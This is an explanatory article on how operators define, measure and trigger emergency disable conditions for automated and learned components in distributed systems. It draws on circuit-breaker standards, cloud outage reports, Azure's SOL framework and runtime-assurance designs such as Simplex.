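# Emergency Disable Conditions and Shared Monitoring for Automated Decision Components in Distributed Systems

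## What it means to disable an automated component in an emergency

A distributed system is a group of computers that do a common job by exchanging messages over a network. Cloud platforms, telephone networks and stock exchanges work this way. The computers share no clock and fail independently, so one part can break while the others keep running. A computer waiting for a reply often cannot determine whether the other computer has failed or is just slow.

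Many distributed systems contain adaptive components, which make decisions automatically and whose behaviour changes with data, learning or context. When such a component starts to do harm, the operator may have to switch it off immediately while everything around it keeps working, which is called an emergency disable. The operator is the organisation that runs that part of the system and is responsible for it, or its staff on duty. Someone must decide beforehand what counts as harm, and a simpler mechanism must be ready to do the component's job while it is off.

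In *SOL*, Wang, Berger and colleagues (2022) counted 77 management programs, or "agents", on the servers of Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, and judged that about a third could benefit from machine learning. One learned agent they tested predicts how many processor cores a server's customers will need over the next 25 milliseconds and lends the idle cores to other work. Nobody can review decisions one by one at that pace, so an operator can only watch the results and keep a way to stop the agent.

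### Failing without crashing

Engineers have long built fault-tolerant systems on the assumption that a component either works or stops. A stopped component is easy to detect because it no longer sends heartbeats, the regular messages that show a monitor that it is running. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) reported in *Gray Failure* that, in their experience at Azure, subtler faults cause most cloud incidents. In one of their examples, the part of a program that handles requests gets stuck while the part that sends heartbeats keeps running, so the monitor registers the program as healthy even though customers get no service. They define gray failure as a case where at least one user of a system observes that it is unhealthy while the system's own observer finds it healthy.

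Adaptive components are prone to this kind of failure because a heartbeat does not show whether a decision was good. Bad input is a common cause. A misconfigured driver, or a counter whose meaning changes between hardware generations, can give a model invalid data, and Wang and colleagues point out that models often keep learning and predicting from it.

*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes how one bad file caused both a crash and a silent failure at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for other firms' websites. Cloudflare uses a learned classifier to score how likely it is that a bot sent each web request. The classifier takes its list of input features from a file that Cloudflare refreshes every few minutes. A change to database permissions filled this file, which normally lists about 60 features, with duplicates and pushed it past a limit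 of 200. On the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic-handling software, the classifier's module crashed and visitors saw error pages. The older version showed no errors but gave every request a score of zero, so customers with rules to block bots got many false positives.

Predictions can also become outdated before they are used. Azure's agents run at lower priority than customers' work, so a busy server may delay an agent for any length of time, and conditions may change before its forecast takes effect. Automation that involves no learning can act on outdated information too. In October 2025 AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lost the network addresses of a major database service in one region. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program that installs address plans first checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, but was then unusually delayed.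 Meanwhile, another copy of the program installed a much newer plan, which the delayed copy overwrote with its old one. A clean-up routine then deleted the old plan as obsolete, which removed every address for the service's regional endpoint.

Sometimes a component's input is accurate and current, but conditions have changed. A model that assumes steady or periodic demand cannot learn a workload that varies at random. The change may be slow with AI agents that manage networks. *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks* (Wu, 2026), a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, describes "agent drift", a gradual decline in performance that seldom produces a failure event, so only continuous monitoring reveals it.

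### From signal to shared record

An emergency disable has six steps: signal, disable condition, switch, fallback, restart and shared record. An invented example shows how they fit together.

Suppose three companies, Ash, Birch and Cedar, each operate one of the three data centres that run a ticket-selling website. Each company runs its own copy of a learned router, which uses the response times published by the sites to decide every second what share of incoming requests to serve locally and what share to pass to the other two sites. One morning Birch updates its measuring software, and its published times change from milliseconds to seconds, so a typical response of 40 milliseconds now appears as 0.04. Ash's router still treats the figure as milliseconds, so Birch appears a thousand times faster than before, and the router sends it nearly all its requests. Birch's machines fall behind until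 responses take eight seconds. Ash's router interprets the published 8 as 8 milliseconds, still far better than the old 40, so it keeps sending requests to Birch while answering every heartbeat and logging no errors.

The *signal* is a measurement that can reveal the harm. Ash times its customers' requests from start to finish on its own clock, so the signal does not depend on the feed that caused the router's error. The *disable condition* is a stated test on that signal, here that more than 5% of requests take longer than two seconds in each of three successive ten-second windows. Half a minute into the trouble, the measurements meet this condition and the router trips. The *switch* removes the router's power to set the shares, though the program may keep running so that staff can inspect it. A *fallback* then takes over, here a fixed table under which Ash serves 80% of its requests itself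 and passes 10% to each of the others. The table handles a sudden rush less well than a healthy router would, but it does not depend on Birch's figures.

*Restart* happens after Ash's staff find and correct the unit error. They let the router calculate shares for an hour without acting on them, compare the results with the table, and then return control to the router. The *shared record* goes to Birch and Cedar as soon as the trip happens. It contains the time, the condition, the measurements behind it and the fallback now in force. Birch learns from it why its load has suddenly dropped. Cedar, whose own router reads the same feed, can look for the error before its customers face delays.

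A hurried designer is most likely to leave out the restart and the record, and the IETF has written rules for both. *Network Transport Circuit Breakers* (Fairhurst, 2017) sets requirements for circuit breakers, which automatically cut off network traffic when congestion stays beyond a limit. Once a breaker has tripped, its reaction must last at least as long as the interval over which it measured the congestion. A human operator will usually have to restore the flow, and an automatic reset should not happen while there is evidence that the congestion continues. The operator should log the trip and the measurements that led to it.

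Huang and colleagues describe an Azure storage server that ran short of capacity, crashed under new write requests and rebooted. Rebooting didn't free any capacity, so when the storage manager sent more writes, the server crashed again. They also describe teams responsible for different subsystems blaming one another for an incident because nobody had clear evidence of the cause.

One episode in the AWS outage of 20 October 2025 followed nearly the whole sequence. AWS's Network Load Balancer spreads connections across many machines, and a separate subsystem checks their health and removes any that fail. During the outage, this subsystem began bringing new machines into service before their network settings had reached them. Healthy equipment failed its checks, passed a moment later and failed again, so it kept dropping out of service and returning. The extra load slowed the checks, and the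 delays triggered an automatic failover that removed still more capacity. According to the timeline AWS later published, its monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 in the morning. Engineers disabled the automatic failover at 9:36, two hours and 44 minutes later. The healthy machines then came back, and the connection errors on the affected load balancers stopped. The engineers turned the failover back on at 2:09 in the afternoon, shortly after the underlying fault had cleared. A preset disable condition could have acted sooner, if someone had thought to write one for a safety mechanism.

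### Shutdown, rollback and guardrails

In an ordinary shutdown, the operator picks the moment, lets work in progress finish and saves whatever the component will need later. An emergency procedure has to work even if the component is hanging or its memory is corrupt. SOL, the framework that Wang and colleagues built for learned agents, therefore requires every developer to supply a function named CleanUp. Engineers on call can run it at any time without knowing how the agent works, whether the agent is working, hanging or already dead, and running it again has no further effect.

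For the agent that lends out idle cores, CleanUp kills the agent and then returns every core to the customers it came from. Killing the process alone would not bring the cores back. Wu similarly complains that operators today stop AI agents by terminating the process, which preserves no state, allows no graceful recovery and leaves no trace of what the agent was doing.

A software rollback replaces the running version of a program with an earlier one. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* explains that the company's engineers try each new release on employees' traffic first, then on growing shares of customers, and that the release system can revert automatically if it detects an anomaly. A rollback works well when the new release caused the fault. It would not have helped Ash, whose router went wrong without any new release there, because last month's version would have misread Birch's figures in the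 same way.

A disable switch controls whether code acts, without removing the code. Programmers often build one as a feature toggle, which Hodgson's *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (2017) describes as a setting that lets a team change a system's behaviour without changing its code. A related article, *Feature Flag*, distinguishes "release toggles", which hide unfinished features, from "ops toggles", which let operations staff control the system's behaviour.

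The line can blur when the fault lies in data. Cloudflare's engineers ended the November outage by stopping the production of new feature files and distributing an earlier one, which amounts to a rollback of the input. The first errors had reached customers at 11:28, and the good file went out at 14:30. Switching off the bot classifier and letting traffic through unscored would have been a disable, and Prince lists more global kill switches among the planned repairs. (A kill switch is a control that disables a component quickly, outside its normal shutdown or release process.)

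Guardrails work on a smaller scale, checking an agent's inputs, outputs or actions and blocking the unacceptable ones while the agent carries on. Wu uses "control" for limits that an operator sets before an agent acts and "intervention" for a reactive, emergency action once something has gone wrong; an emergency disable is an intervention. Wu criticizes guardrails because they typically evaluate one input or output at a time, so a series of individually valid steps can add up to an outcome nobody wanted. If Ash had forbidden its router to move more than ten percentage points of traffic at once, the router could still have sent Birch nearly all the traffic in a handful of permitted moves. The disable condition would have caught the result, because it tests what customers experience, not the size of each step. Operators have good reason to use both, since a guardrail can block one bad action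 without interrupting the rest of the component's work.

### One operator's switch and the whole fleet's

Ash used an operator-local switch, a kill switch that one operator can use on its own part of the system without help or permission from a central service. The switch affects only Ash's part, so Cedar's router may keep flooding Birch, which suffers most and has no switch over either of the others. A fleet-wide switch sends its command to every copy of a component at once. In the invented case, the three companies would have to agree on who may use it and on what evidence.

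The fleet-wide switch is easier to arrange inside a single company, and it suits a fault that every copy shares. AWS's address failure affected one region, but the company then disabled the two responsible programs worldwide until it could fix the underlying flaw.

Changing a whole fleet quickly is also risky. At Cloudflare, a changed setting reaches 90% of servers within seconds, and its engineers trace both the November outage and another on 5 December 2025 to changes that spread this way before anyone had tested them in stages. A mistaken disable command would spread just as fast. Local switches limit such a mistake to one operator, and they still work when the network between sites fails.

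### Missed and unwanted trips

A switch can fail in two ways. A missed trip leaves a harmful component running. An unwanted trip turns off a component that was working acceptably, so customers get the fallback for no reason. The AWS health checks repeatedly caused unwanted trips by removing healthy machines from service.

Reducing the risk of disabling a component too late usually raises the risk of disabling it too early. Fairhurst writes that a network circuit breaker reacts late if its measurement interval is too long, but if the interval is too short, the breaker may trip before gentler mechanisms have had time to work and disrupt the service unnecessarily.

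Some invented figures for Ash's router illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose that even when the router is healthy, one ten-second window in a hundred has more than 5% slow requests by chance. A day contains 8,640 windows, so if a single bad window were enough for a trip, Ash would disable a healthy router about 86 times a day. If the condition requires three bad windows in a row, and windows are independent, the chance at any given point falls to one in a million, or roughly one unwanted trip every four months. However, Ash then needs 30 seconds instead of ten to stop a router that really has failed. The four-month figure is also optimistic because windows aren't fully independent. A rush for concert tickets slows many windows together, so unwanted trips would be more frequent, especially on the days when the router is most useful.

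This tradeoff holds for a given signal, but a better signal can improve both sides of it. If Ash also compared the response times Birch publishes with those it observes on its own requests to Birch, a thousandfold mismatch would expose the unit error within one window. On a busy day with no unit error, both figures would rise together and the router would stay on.

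## How a disable condition is defined and measured

Writing Ash's one-sentence disable condition meant choosing the signal, the window, the limit and the number of repeats, and deciding what should happen if the measurements stop arriving. Fairhurst sets out these choices for network traffic, and most of them also apply to other automated components.

Programs that send data over TCP, the internet's dominant transport protocol, slow down when packets go missing. This is called congestion control. Many audio and video programs don't use TCP, and an operator who carries other people's traffic through a tunnel, which wraps their packets inside other packets, often cannot tell whether the senders slow down. If they don't, they can leave little or no capacity for everyone else on the link. A network circuit breaker is a last resort for this case and should never trip under normal conditions.

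### From packet counts to a trip

The breaker needs a meter at each end of the path. The ingress meter counts the packets that enter during a fixed interval, and the egress meter counts those that leave. Control messages bring the two counts together, and a measurement function calculates the share of packets lost. A trigger function compares that share with a limit. If the share exceeds the limit for long enough, a reaction at the ingress removes the traffic.

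Fairhurst's example trigger is packet loss above 10% in three successive measurements. The table applies it to two invented runs on a tunnel that receives 50,000 packets every ten seconds.

| Interval | Packets out, first run | Loss | Packets out, second run | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44,000 | 12% | 40,000 | 20% |
| 2 | 43,000 | 14% | 46,000 | 8% |
| 3 | 44,500 | 11% | 42,500 | 15% |

The breaker trips at the end of the first run, which loses 18,500 packets. It does not trip in the second, which loses 21,500, because the middle interval is below the limit. Requiring consecutive bad intervals tests whether congestion persists, but can miss heavier losses that come in bursts. Fairhurst also allows a breaker to trip on three bad measurements out of a larger number. If the rule were three out of five, one more bad interval would trip the breaker in the second run.

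The trigger uses a percentage because losing 5,000 packets is severe for a tunnel that carries 20,000 but trivial for one that carries five million. Averaging the percentages from separate intervals can be misleading. Suppose a quiet interval loses 200 of 1,000 packets and a busy one loses 990 of 99,000. The average of 20% and 1% is 10.5%, which is over the limit, but the tunnel has lost only 1,190 of 100,000 packets, or about 1.2%. Fairhurst therefore requires the breaker to add up the counts before calculating the percentage.

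### Letting gentler controls act first

The measurement period must be longer than the time congestion control needs to reduce the sending rate. A sender learns of a lost packet only after at least one round trip, the time it takes for a packet to reach the other end and a reply to return. Flows that share a bottleneck may have very different round-trip times, so the period must be long enough for those with long round trips too. Fairhurst suggests a trigger that works over seconds or tens of seconds.

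By the time the breaker trips, the gentler controls have failed, so it must respond much more severely than they do. Normally it should disable all the traffic that contributed to the congestion. A breaker that only reduces the traffic should cut it by at least a factor of ten, keep measuring, and cut again if the congestion continues. Users will often prefer it to end whole flows instead of dropping packets at random. For example, if a link has to shed most of the load from ten phone calls, ending nine of them can keep the other clear, while random drops could make all ten unintelligible.

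The log of trips and measurements matters partly because the people affected often cannot work out what happened. An application whose traffic stops may be unable to detect that a breaker tripped, or where in the network it tripped. In the first invented run, a useful log entry would contain all six packet counts, so that a colleague could check the arithmetic, rule out a faulty meter and judge whether 10% was a sensible limit.

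### When the reports stop arriving

If a breaker stops receiving measurements, the interpretation depends on how the reports travel. In-band reports follow the same path as the traffic they describe, so whatever blocks one probably blocks the other. Fairhurst advises treating a missing in-band report as possible congestion and tripping the breaker if reports keep going missing. He prefers a breaker that trips when it stops receiving reports that the path is clear over one that waits for a report of congestion, because the congestion may keep that report from arriving.

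Out-of-band reports use a separate route, such as a management network, so their loss reveals little about the traffic. The breaker should not trip when they are lost, because that would turn a monitoring fault into an outage. Staff should log the loss as an abnormal event and investigate it, but the component runs unguarded until they restore the reports. Some systems fall between the two cases. When a network spreads packets over several routes, reports and traffic may take different routes even though both nominally use the same path, so missing reports are weaker evidence of a traffic problem.

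An attacker who can forge reports of high loss can make the breaker cut off healthy traffic. Fairhurst therefore requires protection against forged control messages, and recommends cryptographic authentication where attackers may be on the network path. Any automatic disable condition carries the same risk, because anyone who can alter the signal it relies on can trigger it.

### Fast, slow and managed breakers

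Fairhurst distinguishes three types of network breaker, mainly by timescale. A fast-trip breaker responds only slightly more slowly than the traffic it controls. It suits a single flow, or a few related ones, whose behaviour engineers understand well. With a mixture of many flows, it could trip too early because their combined load may briefly exceed capacity before the senders adjust. A slow-trip breaker responds more slowly and suits such mixtures, for example in a tunnel across the public internet.

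A managed breaker is part of the management system of a network that one operator controls. Fairhurst's example is an emulated telephone circuit, which sends data at a fixed rate and cannot slow down. The breaker measures loss each second and shuts down the circuit after more than three severely bad seconds within a period. It may instead alert an operations centre, where staff can add capacity, shed other traffic or deliberately hold off on a shutdown while they engineer a repair. An unwanted trip does little harm here, because loss heavy enough to threaten other traffic has usually made the circuit unusable already.

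Perkins and Singh (2017), in *Multimedia Congestion Control*, specify a fast-trip breaker for live audio and video. The receiver regularly sends back reports on what has arrived, and the sender should stop if any of four conditions holds:

- **No reports.** The sender has heard nothing from the receiver for three reporting intervals, normally 15 seconds.
- **No progress.** Reports arrive, but several in a row, usually five, show that no new media has reached the receiver.
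- **Excessive rate.** The sender is transmitting more than ten times as fast as a TCP connection could under the same conditions.
- **Unusable media.** Loss or delay has made the sound or picture useless for a significant time. The standard sets no figure, since a phone call tolerates much less delay than a film.

The third condition replaces a fixed loss limit with a formula. In its recommended simple form, the estimated TCP rate is

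X = s / (T × √(2p/3)),

where s is the packet size in bytes, T the round-trip time in seconds and p the fraction of packets lost. Take an invented video call that sends five megabits per second in 1,000-byte packets with a round trip of 0.1 seconds. At 1.5% loss, X is 100,000 bytes per second, or 0.8 megabits, so the limit is eight megabits and the call continues. At 6% loss, X halves and the limit falls to four megabits, so the breaker trips. A fixed 10% limit would have let the call carry on, although it was taking more than twelve times what a TCP sender would get. The breaker averages loss over several reports so that a single burst doesn't end the call. The sender may first cut its rate to about a tenth, perhaps by dropping the video and keeping the sound, but must stop completely if the breaker trips again.

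Perkins and Singh rejected other signals as triggers. These reports include round-trip times too infrequently, and a longer round-trip time may only mean that packets have taken a new route. Variation in packet arrival times can give early warning of congestion but does not show how bad it is or whether it will last. An operator can reasonably send an alert on a signal that is too weak to justify a trip.

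### Circuit breakers between software services

Programmers borrowed the name "circuit breaker" for a mechanism that protects one program from another. Large websites consist of many small services that call each other over the network. If one stops answering, its callers wait, and each waiting call ties up memory and connections until the callers fail too. A software circuit breaker runs in the caller, tracks the results of recent calls and blocks further calls when too many fail. The idea is commonly attributed to Michael Nygard's book *Release It!*, though Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, is not sure it originated there.

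The breaker has three states. While it is *closed*, calls go through and the breaker counts failures. When the failures reach a limit, it becomes *open* and immediately rejects every call with an error, so the caller can turn to a fallback. After a set time it becomes *half-open* and lets a few trial calls through. If they succeed, the breaker closes; if they fail, it opens again and the wait restarts. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* explains that the half-open state protects a recovering service, which may handle a few requests but fail again under the full load.

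The sample code in Martin Fowler's article *Circuit Breaker* sets a threshold of five failures. Five failures matter more in ten calls than in ten thousand, so libraries usually test a failure rate over a window. The table compares the default settings of two open-source libraries, as given in Resilience4j's *CircuitBreaker* (for Java) and Polly's *Circuit breaker resilience strategy* (for Microsoft's .NET platform).

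| Setting | Resilience4j | Polly |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate that opens the breaker | 50% | 10% |
| Window | last 100 calls | 30 seconds |
| Minimum calls before it can trip | 100 | 100 |
| Time open before a trial | 60 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Trial calls | 10 | 1 |

Suppose a service that answers 20 calls a second fails completely. With Resilience4j's defaults, and a window full of successes before the failure, the breaker opens after 50 failed calls, or 2.5 seconds. It rejects calls for a minute, then allows ten trial calls. If five or more fail, it opens again; otherwise it closes and restores full traffic. Microsoft describes a stricter version, in which a single failed trial reopens the breaker.

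A short wait restores a repaired service quickly but can make the breaker switch repeatedly between states while the fault lasts. Microsoft suggests starting with a wait of a few seconds and lengthening it if the failure continues. It also suggests giving administrators a way to open or close the breaker manually.

Software breakers thus routinely restart on their own, whereas Fairhurst expects a human operator to restore most network flows. Perkins and Singh also oppose restarting a media flow automatically unless the sender has reason to think the congestion has cleared. Ideally, they write, a person decides whether to try again, because a person will eventually give up. Automatic restart makes sense where one trial call has almost no effect on the system and clearly shows whether the service has recovered. An adaptive component may not have such a test. Ash's router could pass ten trial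 requests perfectly and still send Birch far too much traffic once it regained control of the shares, so before restoring that control, Ash's staff compared an hour of its calculations with the fixed table.

Resilience4j also has a state in which the breaker records measurements but never opens. An operator could test a new disable condition in this state for a few weeks and see how often the failure rate crossed the limit when nothing was wrong. In another state, the breaker stays open until someone changes it, so it can serve as a manual kill switch. While the breaker is forced open, the library publishes no events except the state change, so anyone who wants a record of the rejected calls must collect it elsewhere.

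### Windows with too little traffic

The minimum number of calls prevents a trip based on too little evidence. If a service receives two calls in a window and one fails, the failure rate is 50%, but two calls are too few to show whether the service is unhealthy. Perkins and Singh apply the same reasoning to media, where their excessive-rate condition ignores senders that transmit very few packets.

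The minimum can also keep a breaker from opening when traffic is low. With Polly's defaults, a service that receives three calls a second gets only 90 in each 30-second window, so its breaker will never open even if every call fails. Resilience4j keeps the last 100 calls regardless of when they arrived, so its breaker will eventually open. But at one call every ten seconds, a total failure would take more than eight minutes to fill half the window. Both libraries leave the breaker closed when they have too few calls to evaluate, whereas the first condition for live media counts missing data as a reason to stop.

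Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Policy Fine-tuning Best Practice* (2025) defines a circuit breaker's "coverage" as the share of time windows with enough traffic to judge the failure rate. It advises engineers to divide their logs into 30-second windows, plot failure rate against number of calls, and set the minimum traffic at the level where the rate stabilizes. If fewer than half the windows reach that minimum, it recommends a longer window, up to five minutes. Each copy of a program runs its own breaker, so uneven load can leave some copies with almost no coverage.

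Microsoft recommends a starting failure limit of 50% or more, well above the platform's default of 10%, so that minor trouble does not open the breaker. Ideally, the team that runs the called service would set the limit, since it knows how far the service can degrade and still be worth calling. A 50% limit is a poor choice for some components, because a service that wrongly refuses one payment in three would stay in use indefinitely.

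### How breakers misfire

Brooker, an engineer at AWS, argues that a breaker can turn a partial failure into a complete one. He imagines a database that divides its records among three machines, or shards, by the first letter of a name: A to H, I to R and S to Z. An event called AaronCon brings a rush of sign-ups, and the first shard fails under the load. The breaker helps no one if it stays closed, but if it opens, Jane and Tracy lose service even though their shards are working.

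Changing the limit doesn't solve this. Suppose 30% of calls go to the overloaded shard and all of them fail. A breaker set at 10% opens and blocks the 70% that would have succeeded, while one set at 50% never opens. Trial calls are unreliable too, because a single one has a 70% chance of reaching a healthy shard. The breaker would then close, collect more failures and open again. To do better, the caller would have to predict whether each call is likely to succeed. Brooker points out that callers usually don't know how the other service divides its work, and mostly shouldn't. Microsoft gives a similar warning about sharded data in its description of the pattern.

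*Method Overloading the Circuit* (Meiklejohn, Stark and colleagues, 2022) describes circuit breaker misfires at DoorDash, a food-delivery company whose platform has more than 500 services. In one simplified case, an ordering service asks a payment service to create, change or cancel payments. To avoid repeating code, a programmer sends all three kinds of request through one shared function and puts a breaker around it. A bug then makes cancellations fail, and the breaker opens and blocks all three, so customers can't place orders even though the payment service can still create payments. A separate breaker for each kind of request would contain this fault. But if a fault affected only takeaway cancellations, the cancellation breaker would also block delivery cancellations, because the two may differ only in a value inside the request.

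In two further incidents, breakers counted errors that were not evidence of a fault in the service they disabled. In the first, a bot crawling DoorDash's site sent malformed requests. An internal service correctly rejected them as bad requests, but the service that had called it turned the rejections into general server errors. A third service counted those errors until its breaker opened, causing an outage for real customers. In the second, one service called four others at once. When the first returned an error, the program cancelled the remaining calls, and a breaker counted the cancellations as failures. It opened against a service that had received no requests. Meiklejohn and colleagues do not say how often breakers misfire or how many outages they prevent, so their cases explain how these faults arise but not whether breakers do more harm than good.

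Their main remedy is to make breakers more selective. They propose one design that uses the chain of calls leading to a request and another that also uses the request's contents. They raise the open question of whether dividing the counts among many breakers would slow detection. With Polly's defaults, a service with ten calls a second gets 300 per window, enough for one breaker to trip. If those calls are divided equally among five breakers, one for each kind of request, each breaker gets 60, which is too few for it to trip.

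Some engineers at Amazon prefer the weaker intervention of limiting retries, the repeat attempts that programs make after a failure. Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* argues that a breaker gives a system a second mode of behaviour, which is hard to test and can lengthen recovery. Retries matter because if each of five layers of services tries a call three times, one customer's request can become 243 queries to a database that is already struggling. Amazon limits them with a token bucket, which lets callers retry freely while they have tokens and only at a fixed slow rate once the tokens run out. Brooker (2022), in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, discusses a related compromise, a breaker that blocks only retries and always lets the first attempt through. Under either scheme, Jane and Tracy would keep their service and the overloaded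 shard would avoid the extra load. Neither scheme helps when the first attempts alone do the damage, as Ash's did to Birch.

By default, these circuit breakers count errors and, in some cases, slow calls, so they don't detect a component that quickly returns wrong answers. A breaker on default settings would have recorded Cloudflare's bot scores of zero as successes. Polly lets programmers count chosen results as failures, so a caller could treat an implausibly long run of zeros as a fault. Someone would have to set that length beforehand, which requires knowing the classifier's usual scores.

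## Safeguards and fallbacks for learned components

An operator has to monitor more than errors to catch a learned component that responds promptly but wrongly. The input data may be bad, the model may have become inaccurate, or its decisions may be hurting customers for some other reason. SOL, a framework that Wang and colleagues built in 2022 for learned agents on Azure's servers, has a separate safeguard for each case. Later researchers have criticized it, but it covers every stage from a bad reading to a clean shutdown.

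### How SOL separates predicting from acting

SOL divides an agent into a model, which learns and predicts, and an actuator, which changes settings on the server. Each runs in its own loop, and the model passes its predictions to the actuator through a queue. Training a model takes far more computation than changing a setting, so on a busy server the model may stall while the actuator can still run. The actuator acts when a prediction arrives or when a maximum wait expires, whichever comes first. If it has no valid prediction by then, it should take a safe action the developer has prepared.

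SOL's model loop collects readings in rounds called epochs. A validation function tests each reading, for example against the range of values the hardware can produce, and only readings that pass reach the model. If too few pass before the epoch's time limit, SOL skips the model update and sends a default prediction from a simple rule that should do little harm, even if it wastes some capacity.

Every prediction and every default has an expiry time, because the data behind them ages. AWS's address program compared its plan with the current one before it was delayed, but not again afterward. Checking an expiry time just before the plan took effect could have stopped the program from applying it.

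SOL also scores the model's accuracy every few epochs. While the score is too low, SOL sends defaults to the actuator, but the model keeps learning and predicting in the background. SOL uses the model's predictions again once they pass the check. Ash's staff did much the same by hand before restarting their router.

The last automatic check measures, independently of the model, whether the agent is harming customers or the server. If it is, SOL runs a function that limits the damage and halts the actuator until the measurements recover. This check often reacts late because the harm has to appear first. If this check also fails, on-call engineers can run the CleanUp function, which stops any agent and restores the server. They can also agree with developers on other signs that CleanUp should be used, such as an agent that keeps stalling.

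### The conditions for three agents

Overclocking runs a processor above its normal speed. This greatly benefits some programs, but it uses much more power and can shorten the hardware's life. Wang and colleagues built an agent, SmartOverclock, that tries to overclock only when a customer's program gains from it. The agent has no access to the inside of the customer's virtual machine, so it uses the number of instructions completed per second as a stand-in for performance. Each second it chooses one of three speeds. It uses its learned policy 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random, so that it keeps detecting changes.

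The agent discards any instruction count below zero or above the processor's maximum. It judges the model by comparing the reward observed while overclocking with the reward expected at normal speed. The reward is a score based on instruction rate and processor speed. If the average difference over the last ten one-second epochs falls below a threshold, the agent ignores the model's choices and uses normal speed, except during the random trials. The actuator also restores normal speed if no valid prediction arrives for five seconds, a delay that at worst wastes a little power.

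The final check estimates how much of the processor's time goes into useful work:

α = (unhalted cycles − stalled cycles) / total cycles.

The agent takes the 90th percentile of α over the past 100 seconds and ends overclocking if that value is below a threshold. A short lull does not end overclocking, because the percentile is low only when about nine tenths of the readings are low. Once work resumes, about ten busy seconds are enough to raise it again.

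The other two agents are SmartHarvest, which lends out idle cores, and SmartMemory, which decides what data can move from fast memory to cheaper, slower memory.

| | SmartHarvest | SmartMemory |
|---|---|---|
| Data it discards | Readings taken while customers use all their cores | Failed memory scans |
| Sign of a bad model | Predictions too often leave customers with no idle cores | Scans miss over 25% of accesses in a test sample |
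| If a prediction is late | Returns all cores after 100 milliseconds | Leaves data where it is |
| Sign of harm | Customers' work waits too long for a core | Over 20% of accesses go to slow memory |
| Response to harm | Returns all borrowed cores | Moves up to 100 of the busiest blocks back to fast memory |

SmartHarvest's data rule excludes readings taken when customers are using all their cores. These readings are accurate, but they don't show whether customers would have used more. A model that learns from them will underestimate demand, and a range check would let them all through. The developer has to know how the measurement works to write this rule.

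### Tests with deliberate faults

Wang and colleagues tested the safeguards by introducing faults on a single Intel server and comparing the results with and without the relevant safeguard. The table reports slow responses as the time within which 99% of requests finish.

| Agent and fault | Measure | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartOverclock, 5% of readings out of range | Loss of performance | 17% | None |
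| SmartOverclock, model always picks top speed | Extra power | 268% | 18% |
| SmartOverclock, prediction 30 seconds late | Extra power | 36% | 3% |
| SmartHarvest, learns from fully used cores | Increase in slow-response time | Up to 40% | Well under 10% |
| SmartMemory, workload that keeps changing | Time within its target | 66% | 90% |

The 268% figure comes from a program that spends its time waiting for a disk and gains nothing from a faster processor. The same broken model performed well with a data store that always benefits from overclocking, so nobody watching that server would have noticed a fault until the workload changed.

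The SmartMemory test shows why the model check and the harm check are both useful. The workload ran for 150 seconds, slept for 80 and repeated, so its memory use kept shifting. With only the harm check, the agent recovered immediately from brief violations of its target, but recovery took minutes when the model stayed inaccurate for several epochs. In that case, the model check avoided the violation by switching to defaults.

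These tests favour SOL somewhat, because the same team chose the faults and wrote the safeguards. The researchers used one server, reasoning that agents on different servers are independent. That is reasonable for a local fault, but a bad driver update could reach thousands of servers and trigger all their agents' fallbacks at once. Testing this kind of common-cause failure would require more servers.

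### Switching while recovery is still possible

SOL resembles the Simplex architecture, an older design from control engineering. Simplex combines an unproven controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that selects which controller runs. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation on Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", describes Simplex as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Simplex was originally designed to test new controllers safely and to upgrade controllers while a system was running.

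Sorting a list is easy to safeguard. A fast, complicated program sorts the list, and a short check confirms that every item is present and in order. If the check fails, a slow program that has been proved correct sorts it again. A wrong answer only causes a delay, because nobody uses the result before the check. But a controller's decisions often take effect immediately, so its monitor has to switch to a fallback before the damage becomes unavoidable.

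Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate this with a car heading for a wall. A car two feet away at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. The monitor therefore has to test whether the brakes could still stop the car. At speed v and maximum deceleration a, stopping takes a distance of

v² / (2a).

A car travelling at 30 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop. If the monitor needs half a second to react, the car covers another 15 metres, so the switch must begin at least 90 metres from the wall.

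Ash's disable condition trips only after customers are already affected, which is tolerable because a queue can drain. Suppose Birch can serve 1,000 requests a second and the router's error raises its arrivals to 1,250. After 30 seconds, 7,500 requests are waiting. If the fallback then cuts arrivals to 750 a second, the queue clears in another 30 seconds. But if the overload also made Birch lose bookings, switching to the fallback would not recover them, so Ash would need a condition that tripped earlier.

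Engineers can work out the recoverable states in advance and store them as a region that the system must not leave. For complicated systems this is often impractical, so the monitor simulates what would happen if the fallback took over now. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 jets works this way, comparing a projected recovery with a map of the terrain. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and his jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unproven controller in this case was a person, and the monitor needed no information about how he flew. The drawback of simulation is that its errors grow as it projects further ahead.

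A monitor for a fast controller also has to be cheap to run. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, generate very short ones automatically. Their example for a quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, calculates a trusted command from the drone's angle η and turning speed ω:

κ = −0.48η − 1.29ω.

If the learned command differs from κ by more than 0.59, the program sends κ instead. With an angle of 0.5 and a turning speed of 0.2, κ is about −0.50, so the program would send a learned command of −0.10 but replace one of 0.30. The program may also replace safe commands, which makes the drone less steady. In tests, programs of this kind intervened about a third less often than those from an earlier method.

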